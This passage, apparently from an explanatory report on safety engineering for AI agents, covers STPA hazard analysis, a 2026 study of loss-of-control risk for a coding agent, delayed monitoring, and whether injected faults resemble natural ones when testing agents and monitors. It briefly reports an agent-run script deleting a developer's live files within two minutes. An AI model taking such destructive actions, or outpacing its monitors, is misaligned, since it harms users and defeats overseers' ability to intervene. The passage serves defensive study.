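2. **Draw the control structure.** A car asks a remote worker to confirm what it sees, the worker answers and the car moves.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** An answer could be missing, wrong, too late or out of date.
4. **Work out how each could happen.** An answer could be too late because many cars asked at once, and a power cut could make them do so.

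This sequence can happen without any car or worker failing. An analyst still has to think of the power cut, but "What could delay the answers?" is a much narrower question than "What could go wrong?" Engineers can also test the effect of a delay without identifying a cause, by delaying every answer by 15 minutes in a simulator.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used STPA and two related methods to study a coding agent inside a typical AI company, reconstructed from public documents. They identified the hazard that safeguards might no longer match what the model could do. They also found that a delay can make a valid intervention useless, and questioned whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay could keep up with an agent. By comparison, the script that deleted a developer's live files finished in under two minutes.

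STPA does not give the probability of an accident, and its results depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards, so a second team can be useful even if the first did careful work.

### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

Critics of fault injection say that artificial faults may differ from natural ones. Dubey's monitor, for example, detected many injected failures in AI agents but ranked the 11 natural failures no better than chance.

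Iannillo and colleagues tried to make their faults realistic by copying the mix of problems in 57,240 online discussions about agent tools. An AI model classified the discussions, and its categories were checked against two researchers' judgements on a sample of 117. About 91% of the faults in the resulting mix were permanent, meaning they recurred until somebody fixed them. The true share may be lower, because people are more likely to report a problem they can reproduce.

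Intermittent faults, which come and go, were also meant to make up 8% of the experiment's faults, but they accounted for only 6 of the 1,905 that occurred. This was because permanent faults recurred at every call, while the injector's settings made intermittent ones fire rarely. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about intermittent faults.

Some evidence suggests that fault injection can rank weaknesses correctly even if its absolute numbers are unreliable. *FaultGene* (2026) used a language model to generate fault tests for a driving system and compared them with earlier tests on real hardware. Both showed the same pattern across driving scenarios and software modules, but the values differed. Since the earlier tests also used injected faults, the agreement doesn't show that either set resembles natural failures.

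How realistic the test faults must be depends on the claim being tested. If the payment service pays out more than $20,000 after receiving nonsense requests, its limit doesn't work, however unlikely those requests are. Estimating how often the agent will overpay requires faults in realistic proportions. Realism matters most for a monitor, because an artificial fault may be much easier to notice than a natural one. The shop can therefore reserve its records of natural failures for testing the monitor rather than tuning it.
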